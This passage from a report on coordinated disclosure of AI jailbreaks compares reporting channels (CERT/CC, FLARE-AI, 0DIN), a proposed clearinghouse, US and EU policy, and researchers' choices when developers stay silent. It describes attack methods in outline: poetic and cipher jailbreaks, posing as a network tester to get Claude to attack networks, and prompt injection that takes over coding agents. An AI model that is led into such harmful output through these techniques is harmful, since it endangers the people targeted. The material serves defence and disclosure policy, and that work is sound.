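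CERT/CC first checks a report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to contact the developer and plans to publish about 45 days after the first attempt. If the developer replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test a fix and notify companies that build on the product. If the developer doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself, sends the developer a reminder and publishes. It normally shows a draft to the developer and the reporter one or two weeks before publishing, and it posts developers' statements even if the developers disagree with its assessment.

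CERT/CC may publish before the planned date if attackers are using the flaw, or after it if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. Because the same date applies to everyone, a developer that CERT/CC notifies late has less time, as happened to X with the 2025 note on two jailbreaks.

CERT/CC runs its cases on a web platform called VINCE. According to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*, as they stood in 2024, a company without a VINCE account cannot view a report or take part in the case. Some of the blank entries in the 2025 note may therefore come from companies that received the notice but never created an account.

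A researcher who submits a report to CERT/CC accepts that it has the final say over coordination and over what appears on its website. She still owns the information and may publish it herself at any time, so she has much more freedom than under the developers' bounty agreements. This also means that the embargo depends on her goodwill.

CERT/CC can also turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. This could exclude many jailbreaks, since the two in the 2025 note worried CERT/CC mainly because they worked on multiple models. A jailbreak that works on only one model might not get a note, although CERT/CC did publish one for Time Bandit.

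CERT/CC staff described their experience with AI cases in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (Householder and co-authors, 2024). Longpre and colleagues cite it as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws within their existing procedures, although AI researchers still rarely use them.

One of its co-authors, Lauren McIlvenny, leads the AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which reviews such reports with CERT/CC. In the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she argues that a reporter may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other companies' products share it. A coordinator can check this, which is fairly easy for a jailbreak because anyone with the right accounts can try the same prompt elsewhere. An established coordinator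 is probably also more likely to reach someone at each company who will act on the result.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and more than 30 other researchers, proposed a way to make such coordination routine. MIT News summarises the plan as a standard flaw report, infrastructure provided by developers for receiving these reports, and a system for sharing information about flaws between developers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that a report about a model's outputs should state how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts. An engineer would then know how many attempts to make before dismissing the report.

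Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, he says some people post jailbreaks on X and others tell only one company. Some keep quiet because they fear a ban or prosecution.

For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, 14 were academics and four came from coordination bodies. The table shows eight of the systems, with a range where the number of questions depends on earlier answers.

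| Reporting system | Whose products it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | Any | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
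| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |

Of the 12, three accept anonymous reports, nine have a route to public disclosure and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The last figure overstates how much coordination happens, because the researchers counted any organisation that had such a process, however little it used it. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors or make them public. One of the eight, the OECD's reporting framework, had no public submission form at the time. The Anthropic form apparently belonged to the disclosure programme that the company closed in May 2026.

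Recipients told the researchers that they need to know whether a flaw is public, or soon will be, to decide what to handle first. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collect this information. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on reports involving child sexual abuse material, even though a researcher who keeps or sends such material may be committing a crime.

Reporters wanted forms with few questions, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw and send it to the right team. Many of the AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, and more still had not heard of CERT/CC or similar coordinators, so even a perfect form would not have helped them. This lack of awareness is probably the easiest problem to solve. The FLARE-AI website lists 15 reporting systems and advises on when to use each.

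### One report in FLARE-AI

The study includes a sample report about a researcher who recovered part of the parameters of OpenAI models through the company's programming interface. In the first of the form's eight steps, the reporter answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the normal process ends and the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. In the sample, the first two answers are yes, so the software treats the report as both an incident and a case of malicious use, and shows the questions for those types.

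The reporter then identifies herself and the affected system. Contact details are optional, and "unknown" is an accepted answer for the model. Later fields cover severity, who could be harmed, which policy the behaviour may violate and how to reproduce it. The sample lists high severity, developers and organisations as the affected parties, and a planned publication date within 30 days. At least six fields are required, and a thorough reporter may fill in up to 30.

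In the last step, the reporter downloads the report in a machine-readable format and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects recipients based on her earlier answers, such as the developer of a model she named. She can also keep the file and send it herself, because the software does not store reports by default.

The sample also shows that an engineer may have to write back to ask what happened to which model, even when the form is complete. It lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the researcher claims full recovery of the relevant parameters only for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It records real-world harm, although the researcher found the flaw through testing and describes no victim apart from OpenAI, which lost some secrecy.

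Delivery was the least finished part when the tool opened on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. CERT/CC is one confirmed destination, since Carnegie Mellon University lists VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform, among the connected pathways. Longpre and colleagues also report commitments from several of the organisations that helped design the form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design it, but that does not necessarily mean they have agreed to accept reports through the form.

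Neither the launch post nor the university's announcement gives usage figures. The evidence that the tool works comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the designers then fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave testing whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs to future research.

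If the tool succeeds, it could also make the recipients' work harder. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that such schemes have to manage large numbers of reports, many of them minor, and need a credible organisation behind them. Security researchers told the tool's designers that people would submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts. Sending each of those reports to a dozen companies multiplies the work.

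### 0DIN and the Frontier Model Forum

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI, pays researchers and coordinates with the affected companies. It takes reports about any developer's model and has a route to publication. Longpre and colleagues found that nine of the ten fields on its form are required and that it does not accept anonymous reports.

A buyer that is independent of the developers has a reason to reward jailbreaks that work on many companies' models. 0DIN's scoring formula gives more points to techniques that affect more companies, while a developer running its own bounty has no particular reason to pay more for a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models. If 0DIN's payments follow its scores, researchers have a reason to check how many companies a flaw affects before they report it. 0DIN cannot change anyone's model, so it still depends on the developers to fix the flaw.

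The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is between developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Forum members to exchange both jailbreaks and datasets for strengthening safeguards, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. This could be faster than going through any outside coordinator, because recipients can immediately use the data to train a filter. But a researcher cannot start the process, and a developer outside the Forum would have to learn of the flaw some other way.

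### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse that would combine these functions. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on four developers' models. The clearinghouse would verify her identity and have her sign a limited confidentiality agreement. Outside specialists would check whether the models' answers were accurate and dangerous, using a rubric that all the leading developers had helped write.

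The clearinghouse would then notify the four developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave the developers a reasonable period to fix the problem. It could also help the developers share defences, for instance by hosting a dataset for training filters. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish her work with credit and pay her from a fund the developers financed. It would also publish statistics on how often each model failed, how severely, and how long its developer took to fix the problem.

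This would improve on CERT/CC, which does not specialise in judging whether a model's account of a pathogen is accurate and whose published procedure includes no bounty. The statistics would also provide much of the missing evidence on how developers respond.

The clearinghouse would need money for specialists, staff and secure storage as well as bounties. If developers paid for this, it would depend on the companies whose repair times it published, and a developer with embarrassing results could withdraw. Public funding would avoid that problem. CERT/CC, for example, had Defense Department funding when it adopted its 45-day rule, so a software maker could not punish it by cancelling a subscription.

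Government funding creates a different problem because CERT/CC's policy lists sponsors among the trusted parties that may receive details before publication. This seems reasonable when a sponsor needs to protect its own computers, but a military sponsor might also want to use a jailbreak that unlocks help with hacking. Researchers in other countries would have good reason to worry about that.

The clearinghouse would also have to limit who sees the prompts. CERT/CC often shares a software flaw with companies whose products are not vulnerable, in case they can help. But each additional person who receives a biological jailbreak could use it to extract dangerous instructions or could leak the method. The affected developers and a few specialists need the full prompt, but a government office may need only a description, the names of the models and when the developers expect to fix the problem.

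Barton-Cooper and Gleave would require identity checks for everyone who submits a jailbreak. The checks make sense for people who receive payment or see other researchers' findings, but requiring them of everyone could deter someone who found a dangerous jailbreak by accident or who fears losing an account. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports without paying the senders or giving them access to anything.

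The proposal would not compel a developer to act. A coordinator's main leverage is the threat of publication. This works well for software because customers can apply a workaround or stop using the product. Users can do much less about a jailbreak, and the people at risk from it may not use the model at all. Publishing the prompt would only increase the danger to them. The clearinghouse would instead have to publish that a named model was still vulnerable after a certain number of days, and hope that this embarrassed the developer or worried its business customers.

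That might be enough for a company that advertises its safeguards, but it would probably have little effect on one that does not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse's records could later support mandatory deadlines for fixes, which only governments could enforce.

The most serious objection is that a store of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of unfixed flaws could attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping one, but the clearinghouse would have to keep one if it hosted shared datasets for training filters. Its jailbreaks would also stay dangerous longer than software bugs, because old jailbreaks keep working on copies of open-weight models and may work again on a developer's next release.

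Deleting each prompt after the repair would reduce the risk, but nobody at the clearinghouse could then test whether the flaw had returned. The clearinghouse could start more cautiously by keeping only descriptions, dates and test results, and leaving the prompts with the researcher and the affected developers. Developers would then have to exchange training data directly, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. This would make the clearinghouse less useful, but a thief would get much less from it, and it could still notify everyone, set a date and publish the statistics.

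### What governments offer and require

The US government has an AI clearinghouse, but it handles software vulnerabilities, which are a different kind of flaw. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury and several security agencies to set it up with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure (Executive Order 14409). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, it coordinates scanning for vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps to distribute patches. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order gave few details. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to another law firm, Steptoe.

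Carnegie Mellon University says FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could be part of the government's reporting chain. This is plausible for a conventional security bug in an AI product, but a jailbreak would qualify only if officials stretched the meaning of "software vulnerability".

CISA published a playbook on AI security in January 2025, with one checklist for sharing details of attacks in progress and another for new vulnerabilities. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes it as a resource for security analysts, incident responders and other technical staff. It may be less useful to independent researchers. The CISA form in the FLARE-AI survey is for security incidents, so it would be a poor fit for a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet.

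A bill in Congress comes closer to what researchers have asked for. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to run a voluntary programme for reporting and tracking AI flaws, in consultation with CISA. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists common definitions, technical standards and a national database among the bill's aims. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill.

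It is less clear how much the bill would help outsiders. The office of Rep. Deborah Ross describes a programme through which developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, but the committee's summary does not limit who may report. If only developers could contribute, the database would leave out cases in which a researcher believes she has found a flaw and the developer disagrees. The programme is also voluntary, so a developer that ignores messages to its safety inbox could ignore the programme as well.

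Lawmakers have shown more interest in making developers report incidents. PYMNTS describes a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also covers incident reporting, for high-risk systems. Researchers usually find a jailbreak before anyone has been harmed, so a duty to report incidents might not cover even a serious finding.

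Among the laws that Longpre and colleagues review, cybersecurity laws come closest to requiring AI developers to accept vulnerability reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process, and its NIS 2 Directive requires the same of organisations that run critical infrastructure. In the United States, civilian federal agencies and the government's IT contractors must have a disclosure policy. An AI developer covered by one of these rules could probably comply by running a channel that accepts conventional security bugs but excludes jailbreaks, as several developers already do. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring developers to accept reports of failed safeguards and to send a reasoned reply within a set number of days, which wouldn't require deciding what counts as a fix.

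## What researchers do when a report goes unanswered, and why some publish a dataset

A researcher who hears nothing from a developer often can't tell whether anyone has read her report. Software security has deadlines for this situation, but there is no settled custom for how long to wait before discussing a jailbreak in public. She has at least seven options and can try several in turn.

| Option | What it gains | What it costs |
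|---|---|---|
| Wait and send reminders | The developer gets more time, and she keeps its goodwill | Other people may find the flaw in the meantime |
| Find a personal contact | The report may reach someone who can act on it | It takes time and depends on luck or connections |
| Announce the finding without the method | Public pressure, and a dated claim to the discovery | Outsiders can't check the claim, and attackers learn where to look |
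| Publish the prompts | Anyone can confirm the flaw | Anyone can use it |
| Publish a dataset | A test that others can repeat on many models, and academic credit | It takes much more work, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards |
| Sell the finding | Money | The buyer may decide who learns of the flaw |
| Drop it | No further effort, and no further risk to her account | The flaw may stay open, and the public learns nothing |

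Researchers have a good reason to try private options before posting a working prompt, because they can still publish it later but can't take it back once it is public.

### Waiting and finding a personal contact

Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University reported one jailbreak to three developers in spring 2026, with very different results. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), Rivasseau describes emailing Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, and receiving "no meaningful feedback". Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One answered, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams.

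OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its form, and its support staff said they had passed the findings on. Google did not reply to two reports sent through the reporting tool inside Gemini.

These results are not a fair ranking of the companies. Google's in-app tool wasn't suited to reports about a method. The attack worked fully on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic planned to retire, but only minimally on Sonnet 4.5, which may have made the report less urgent. Still, the report reached Anthropic only because Rivasseau thought to look for email addresses in research papers, which an academic might try but a hobbyist probably wouldn't.

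Rivasseau kept the findings private at first to give the companies time. The paper appeared in September 2026, about four months after the May reports.

Another group contacted many more companies and waited slightly longer to publish. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way to infer the subject of someone's encrypted conversation with a chatbot from patterns in the network traffic. Its researchers notified 28 companies in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defences in place. Other companies had declined to act, and the researchers wrote that several "remain unresponsive despite multiple follow-up attempts". They did not say how many companies were in each group, so the response rate is unknown.

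xAI dealt with this flaw by August 2025. Two months later, it sent Barton-Cooper nothing but an automated reply about a universal jailbreak. Whisper Leak exposed users' private conversations and resembled a conventional security bug, which may explain the difference. A researcher deciding how long to wait should therefore look at how the company treats her kind of flaw, since its record on other flaws may tell her little.

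### Announcing a finding without the method

In November 2025, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome and the AI company Dexai showed that harmful requests written as poems could get past many models' safeguards. They tested 25 models, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on some developers' models (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*).

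The researchers had alerted all the companies before publishing and offered them the full dataset, according to Euronews (2025). By early December, only Anthropic had responded, confirming that it was reviewing the study. The researchers still didn't release the harmful poems, according to Kaspersky's *Jailbreaking in verse*. They published the success rates and a description of the technique.

Keeping the poems private probably gave less protection than keeping a complicated prompt private would have, because the basic idea fits in one sentence and anyone who has read it can try writing a poem. But they would still have to write the poems and find out which ones work, whereas with the full dataset they would have had tested attacks on a range of dangerous subjects.

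Barton-Cooper made a similar choice about a universal jailbreak he discovered in September 2025. He had planned to open-source a research tool that generated fictional records of AI agents misbehaving. When he found that a few hours of changes could turn the tool's main prompt into the jailbreak, he kept the prompt private and began contacting the affected developers. Some fixed the problem, but others kept releasing models with the same weakness.

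Barton-Cooper eventually published success rates for 23 models from seven developers. He also named the general techniques, all of which other people had already documented, but left out the prompt and the details of how he combined them. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can ask for the full version. He was unsure whether even the limited version was safe, because attackers could also use the success rates to find the weakest models, but he decided that defenders and the public needed to know.

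Grok was among the easiest models to jailbreak when he first tried the prompt, but in his later tests, newer versions resisted it much better. SpaceXAI has not confirmed that it acted on his report, and the improvement may have come from unrelated work. A developer that doesn't reply may still have acted, and a researcher can find out only by testing again.

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who usually publishes jailbreaks, withheld one that was claimed to be universal. Outsiders can't confirm a jailbreak they haven't seen, so whether they believe such a claim depends heavily on the reputation of the person making it. Barton-Cooper's figures are also hard to check without the prompt, but the developers that received it can repeat his tests.

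Researchers also withhold prompts when they have no dispute with a developer. *ADVERSA* (2026) found jailbreaks in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its author told none of the companies because the attacks used widely known kinds of framing and revealed no new technical flaw. The paper still omits the exact prompts and offers them to researchers on request.

### Publishing flaws, and keeping them for use or sale

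Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, put much more pressure on companies in August 2025 by publishing a series of posts about flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents. In *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace the Red, 2025), he promised more than 20 posts about products such as ChatGPT Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. He had first reported the flaws to the companies responsible. Many fixed them quickly, some within days, but others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped answering him.

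Rehberger was open about wanting to expose the companies that didn't respond. The project's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), says he hoped to "encourage accountability and timely action". But he said his main purpose was to raise awareness, and he had first thought of such a series more than two years earlier, when ChatGPT introduced plugins.

The flaws also suited publication better than most jailbreaks do. Some of them let an attacker take over a programmer's computer through a prompt injection, so the people at risk were the products' own users, who could turn off a feature or choose another product once they knew about the danger. Rehberger also made it easier to compare how the companies behaved by publishing so many flaws in one month.

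LayerX, a security firm, told the press about a flaw after Anthropic had left it unfixed for weeks. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article from May 2026, reports that LayerX could get Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. Fixing the flaw might also have prevented companies from using Claude to test their own networks. Anthropic may have left it unfixed on purpose, but a researcher can't tell a deliberate decision from neglect unless the developer explains.

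The same article says that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so that developers won't fix them before they can be used. A researcher who wants money can sell to 0DIN, which passes findings to the affected developers, instead of to such people. A buyer with no obligation to tell developers has a strong incentive to keep the flaw open for as long as it is useful.

### Why deadlines work for software

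Economists studied how deadlines affect software companies long before researchers began jailbreaking chatbots. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choices of a company, which decides when to patch a flaw, and a public-interest body such as CERT/CC, which decides how long to keep the flaw secret. A faster patch costs the company more to develop, but a slower one leaves its customers exposed for longer. Since the company bears only part of its customers' losses, it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society.

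A publication deadline increases what a company stands to lose by delaying a patch. While the flaw is secret, only attackers who discover it themselves can use it. Publication lets many more attackers use it, so customers lose more, and so does the company, which bears part of those losses. The company can avoid much of this harm by releasing the patch before publication.

In the model, the public body therefore does best by setting a shorter period of secrecy than the company would choose. The company then sometimes releases its patch on the day that period ends. The researchers also found that giving a company more time doesn't always lead to a better patch.

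Two years later, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) compared these ideas with records of real flaws from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a flaw with a 1% chance of being patched each day would take 100 days to patch on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40.

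Companies also patched severe flaws faster. They responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC disclosed the flaw, which suggests that they take a report more seriously if it comes from an established coordinator. However, the main estimate measures what happens after publication, while the model mostly describes what a company does to avoid publication. Project Zero's record is better evidence that the threat of publication works on its own, at least when a well-known team makes it.

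The model fits jailbreaks less well. It assumes that a patch largely ends the danger to customers who install it, but a jailbreak may still work after the company adds a new filter or releases a new open-weight version. The model also assumes that the company shares its customers' losses, whereas a jailbreak may mostly endanger people who are not its customers.

The threat to publish is also less believable for AI than for software. A software company knows that Project Zero will publish on the deadline because it has done so before. A developer that receives a biological jailbreak may reasonably expect that a responsible researcher will never publish the prompt, so the threat of full publication is weakest for the most dangerous jailbreaks. A researcher can more believably threaten to announce only that the model is still vulnerable, as the proposed clearinghouse could.

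### How silence changes the decision

An example with invented numbers shows why a researcher might reasonably wait at first and later change her mind. Suppose she wants to minimise the harm a jailbreak causes over the next 12 months. While the jailbreak is private and unfixed, people who discover it independently cause 10 units of harm a month. If the developer is working on her report, it will fix the flaw after three months, for a total of 30 units. If the developer isn't working on it, the flaw stays open all year, for a total of 120 units.

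She could instead publish a description and success rates without the prompts. Harm then rises to 12 units a month, but public pressure leads to a fix after six months, for a total of 72. If she publishes the prompts, harm rises to 40 units a month and the fix takes two months, for a total of 80.

When she sends the report, she thinks there is a 60% chance the developer will work on it. The expected harm from waiting is therefore 66 units (60% of 30, plus 40% of 120), which is less than the harm she would cause by publishing anything.

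Suppose that a developer working on a report replies within a month 90% of the time, while one that isn't never replies. After a month of silence, the researcher should lower her estimate of the chance that the developer is working on her report from 60% to about 13%. (There was a 6% chance that the developer would work on the report and stay silent, and a 40% chance that it would ignore the report, and 6 divided by 46 is about 0.13.) The table compares her choices on the two dates, counting the harm over the 12 months after each.

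| Choice | Expected harm on the day she reports | Expected harm after a silent month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 66 | 108 |
| Publish a description | 72 | 72 |
| Publish the prompts | 80 | 80 |

Waiting stops being a researcher's best choice when her estimate of the chance that the developer is working on her report falls below about 53%. An automatic reply would not raise that estimate much, because a developer that ignores every report can send one too. A short message from an engineer would raise it considerably, so it takes developers very little effort to persuade researchers to wait.

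Her decision also depends on how quickly publication would lead to a fix. Publishing the prompts would cause 40 units of harm and be the best choice on both dates if it got the flaw fixed in one month instead of two. If the jailbreak worked on an open-weight model and nobody could fix the existing copies, publishing the prompts would cause 480 units over the year, compared with 144 for a description and 120 for saying nothing. The 2010 study estimated the effect of publication for ordinary software, but a researcher with a jailbreak has to guess at it.

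### Transluce's disclosure policy

Researchers can avoid making this decision under pressure by setting rules before they find anything. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which Transluce generally reports to developers before disclosing them publicly, from behavioural flaws, which it considers case by case.

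To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly undesirable, and fixable through a specific, feasible technical change. Malicious people must also be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near future. This category mostly covers conventional security bugs but also includes a small minority of severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that unlock help with hacking or biological weapons.

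Transluce generally publishes a flaw within 60 days of telling the developer about it. It will agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem, so a developer can't gain time by staying silent. If the flaw may also affect other companies' models, Transluce may tell those companies too.

Most problems with a model's behaviour, including flattery, manipulation and harmful responses to people in a mental health crisis, fall into the other category. Transluce decides whether to warn the developer first by considering whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to implement it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to distressed users, for example, attackers gain little from knowing about it, while parents and patients could immediately use the information to choose a safer product.

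The distinction makes sense, but Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability fits jailbreaks poorly. Developers often say that jailbreaks have no specific fix, and if that were true, a universal jailbreak would not meet the definition. Transluce presumably counts a new filter as a fix. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the flaw it was least able to fix was not one that developers should be warned about in advance.

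Transluce also makes exceptions. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially if a flaw affects an open-weight model that nobody can patch. It may skip advance warning for developers that have retaliated against researchers or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. The second exception could apply to many of the companies in the Edinburgh study. If Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement to get special access to a model, the agreement may prevent it from following its usual rules.

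Other evaluators may adopt similar policies. According to Transluce, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4). A shared standard could make deadlines more believable because developers would expect every evaluator to follow its own published policy. The standard would not bind independent researchers such as Rivasseau.

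### Why a dataset can be more useful than a report

A report usually shows that an attack worked a few times, which a developer can dismiss as bad luck. A dataset lets researchers estimate how often the attack works. If 60 of 200 independent prompts succeed, the estimated rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The developer can still object to the choice of prompts, but can't dismiss the result as a fluke.

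Large datasets can also make a result look more certain than it is. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an AI industry consortium, contains versions of only 24 original requests in each category of harm, altered repeatedly with different jailbreaks. Versions of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together, so 200 of them contain less information than 200 unrelated requests.

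A short program can also run a dataset's prompts on a dozen developers' models and compare the results, which is much quicker than filling in a dozen reporting forms. If the dataset is public, a developer that doesn't read its emailed reports can still download it, and so can companies that build products on that developer's model.

Perhaps the most practical advantage of a dataset is that the researcher can run it again after a developer claims to have fixed the flaw, and see how much the success rate has changed. She learns more if she has kept some prompts private, as Transluce reserves the right to do.

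Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she sends the developer 100 prompts and withholds 100 similar ones. Both sets succeed 60% of the time. After the fix, the prompts she sent work 2% of the time and the ones she withheld work 45% of the time. The developer has mostly blocked her specific examples, and the technique still often works with other prompts. If she had only one prompt to test, she would probably have concluded that the flaw was fixed.

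A researcher can let others check her evidence without publishing anything. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), the researchers kept a restricted set of full transcripts, which they shared with the affected developers for repairs and retesting, and with peer reviewers in confidence. They could also give both groups a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that would no longer match if someone changed the files. An auditor could then confirm that everyone had received the same evidence.

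A researcher who has signed no agreement can publish a dataset without asking the developer for permission, although she may lose her account if the developer thinks her tests broke its usage rules. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes a way to remove models' safeguards through the services that let customers retrain them. The researchers first told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, filed a formal report six days later and received a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that they understood the problem and gave permission to publish. This went smoothly because both companies answered, but a researcher who waits for permission from a silent company could wait indefinitely.

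Academics also get more credit for a dataset than for a private report, because other groups can cite the dataset each time they use it. Rivasseau points out that jailbreaks rarely qualify for bounties and don't receive CVE numbers, so the people who find them often get neither payment nor formal credit.

Software researchers raised the same problem years ago. *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, a post on Adam Shostack's security blog, complains that one set of disclosure guidelines gave academics too little. It suggests that the duty to keep quiet could have ended 90 days after a patch, with the release of exploit code and test cases. That arrangement would be good for jailbreaks too, but it depends on a patch date, which a developer who doesn't respond never provides.

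A researcher can get several of these advantages from a private dataset, since she can still publish the success rates, retest the model and give the prompts to developers that answer. Publishing the dataset helps most when she wants strangers to repeat the test or hopes to reach developers she couldn't contact. But publication is permanent, so MLCommons judged its material by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

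### Whether silence causes researchers to publish datasets

Researchers who explain why they released an attack dataset tend to give ordinary scientific reasons. There is little evidence that researchers publish their prompts out of frustration after a developer fails to answer a report.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studied hidden instructions that people had placed in projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The researchers released the instructions they collected, including working attacks, with a warning never to feed them to an agent that can act. They argued that withholding the attacks would keep agent developers from testing against realistic examples. The attacks they reported were already public, and most of them targeted projects whose agents other researchers had discussed openly.

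*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) combines prompts from four earlier academic collections into a set of 1,554 to provide a cleaner test of whether models will write harmful code. Before the release, the researchers consulted the maintainers of the earlier collections, who had more reason to care about the release than any single AI developer. Because the prompts were already public, an unanswered jailbreak report would have had little bearing on the decision to publish.

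The researchers who did describe getting no reply were more cautious. Bisconti and colleagues kept their poems private, while Rivasseau and the *Whisper Leak* researchers delayed publication. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but none of them suggests that researchers publish everything out of frustration at being ignored.

Some researchers also withhold data without reporting that a developer ignored them. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested how easily ten models would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers told the affected developers before publication and withheld the full set of prompts to prevent misuse. Such decisions probably depend more on how dangerous the material is than on how the developer responds.

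Silence could still affect when a dataset is published without being the reason for publishing it. A researcher who has already built one may postpone its release if a developer asks for time, and go ahead if nobody asks. *No, of Course I Can!*, which describes an attack, came out after both companies had responded well, so publication alone doesn't show that a developer ignored the researchers.

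Researchers may also leave their reasons out of their papers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined 80 papers on the security of language systems and found that 41 contained no discussion of ethics. Some of those researchers may have written to developers and heard nothing, but readers cannot tell. The link between unanswered reports and public datasets is therefore mostly inferred from the advantages that a dataset offers. Rehberger gives the clearest statement that unresponsive companies influenced a decision to publish, but he published individual flaws, not a dataset.

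## Who gains when an attack dataset is published

A researcher who publishes an attack dataset can't choose who downloads it. Developers can use it to test and repair their models, and other researchers can use it to check the original results, but people who want harmful output can copy its prompts. What each group gains depends largely on which parts of the dataset the researcher releases.

### The parts of a dataset

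A complete attack dataset contains harmful requests, attack prompts, model replies and labels that record which attacks succeeded. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published all four in *JailbreakBench*. One of its 100 requests is for a phishing email, and the dataset stores that request with the prompts that different attacks used to get it past a model's safeguards, the text the model wrote, and a label for whether each attack worked.

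Requests alone give attackers little, since they already know what they want and a model with working safeguards will refuse. Developers gain more, because they can compare models by giving each one the same requests. Specialised subjects are an exception, as a non-expert may not know what to ask. The public version of *ADVERSA* leaves out the descriptions of two of its test goals.

The prompts are the most useful part of a published attack dataset for both attackers and developers. Attackers can paste them into a model without understanding why they work, and developers can use them to train a filter.

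The model replies in an attack dataset can do harm by themselves, because someone who finds harmful instructions there no longer needs a model to get them. The replies help defenders mainly by letting other people check the dataset's labels.

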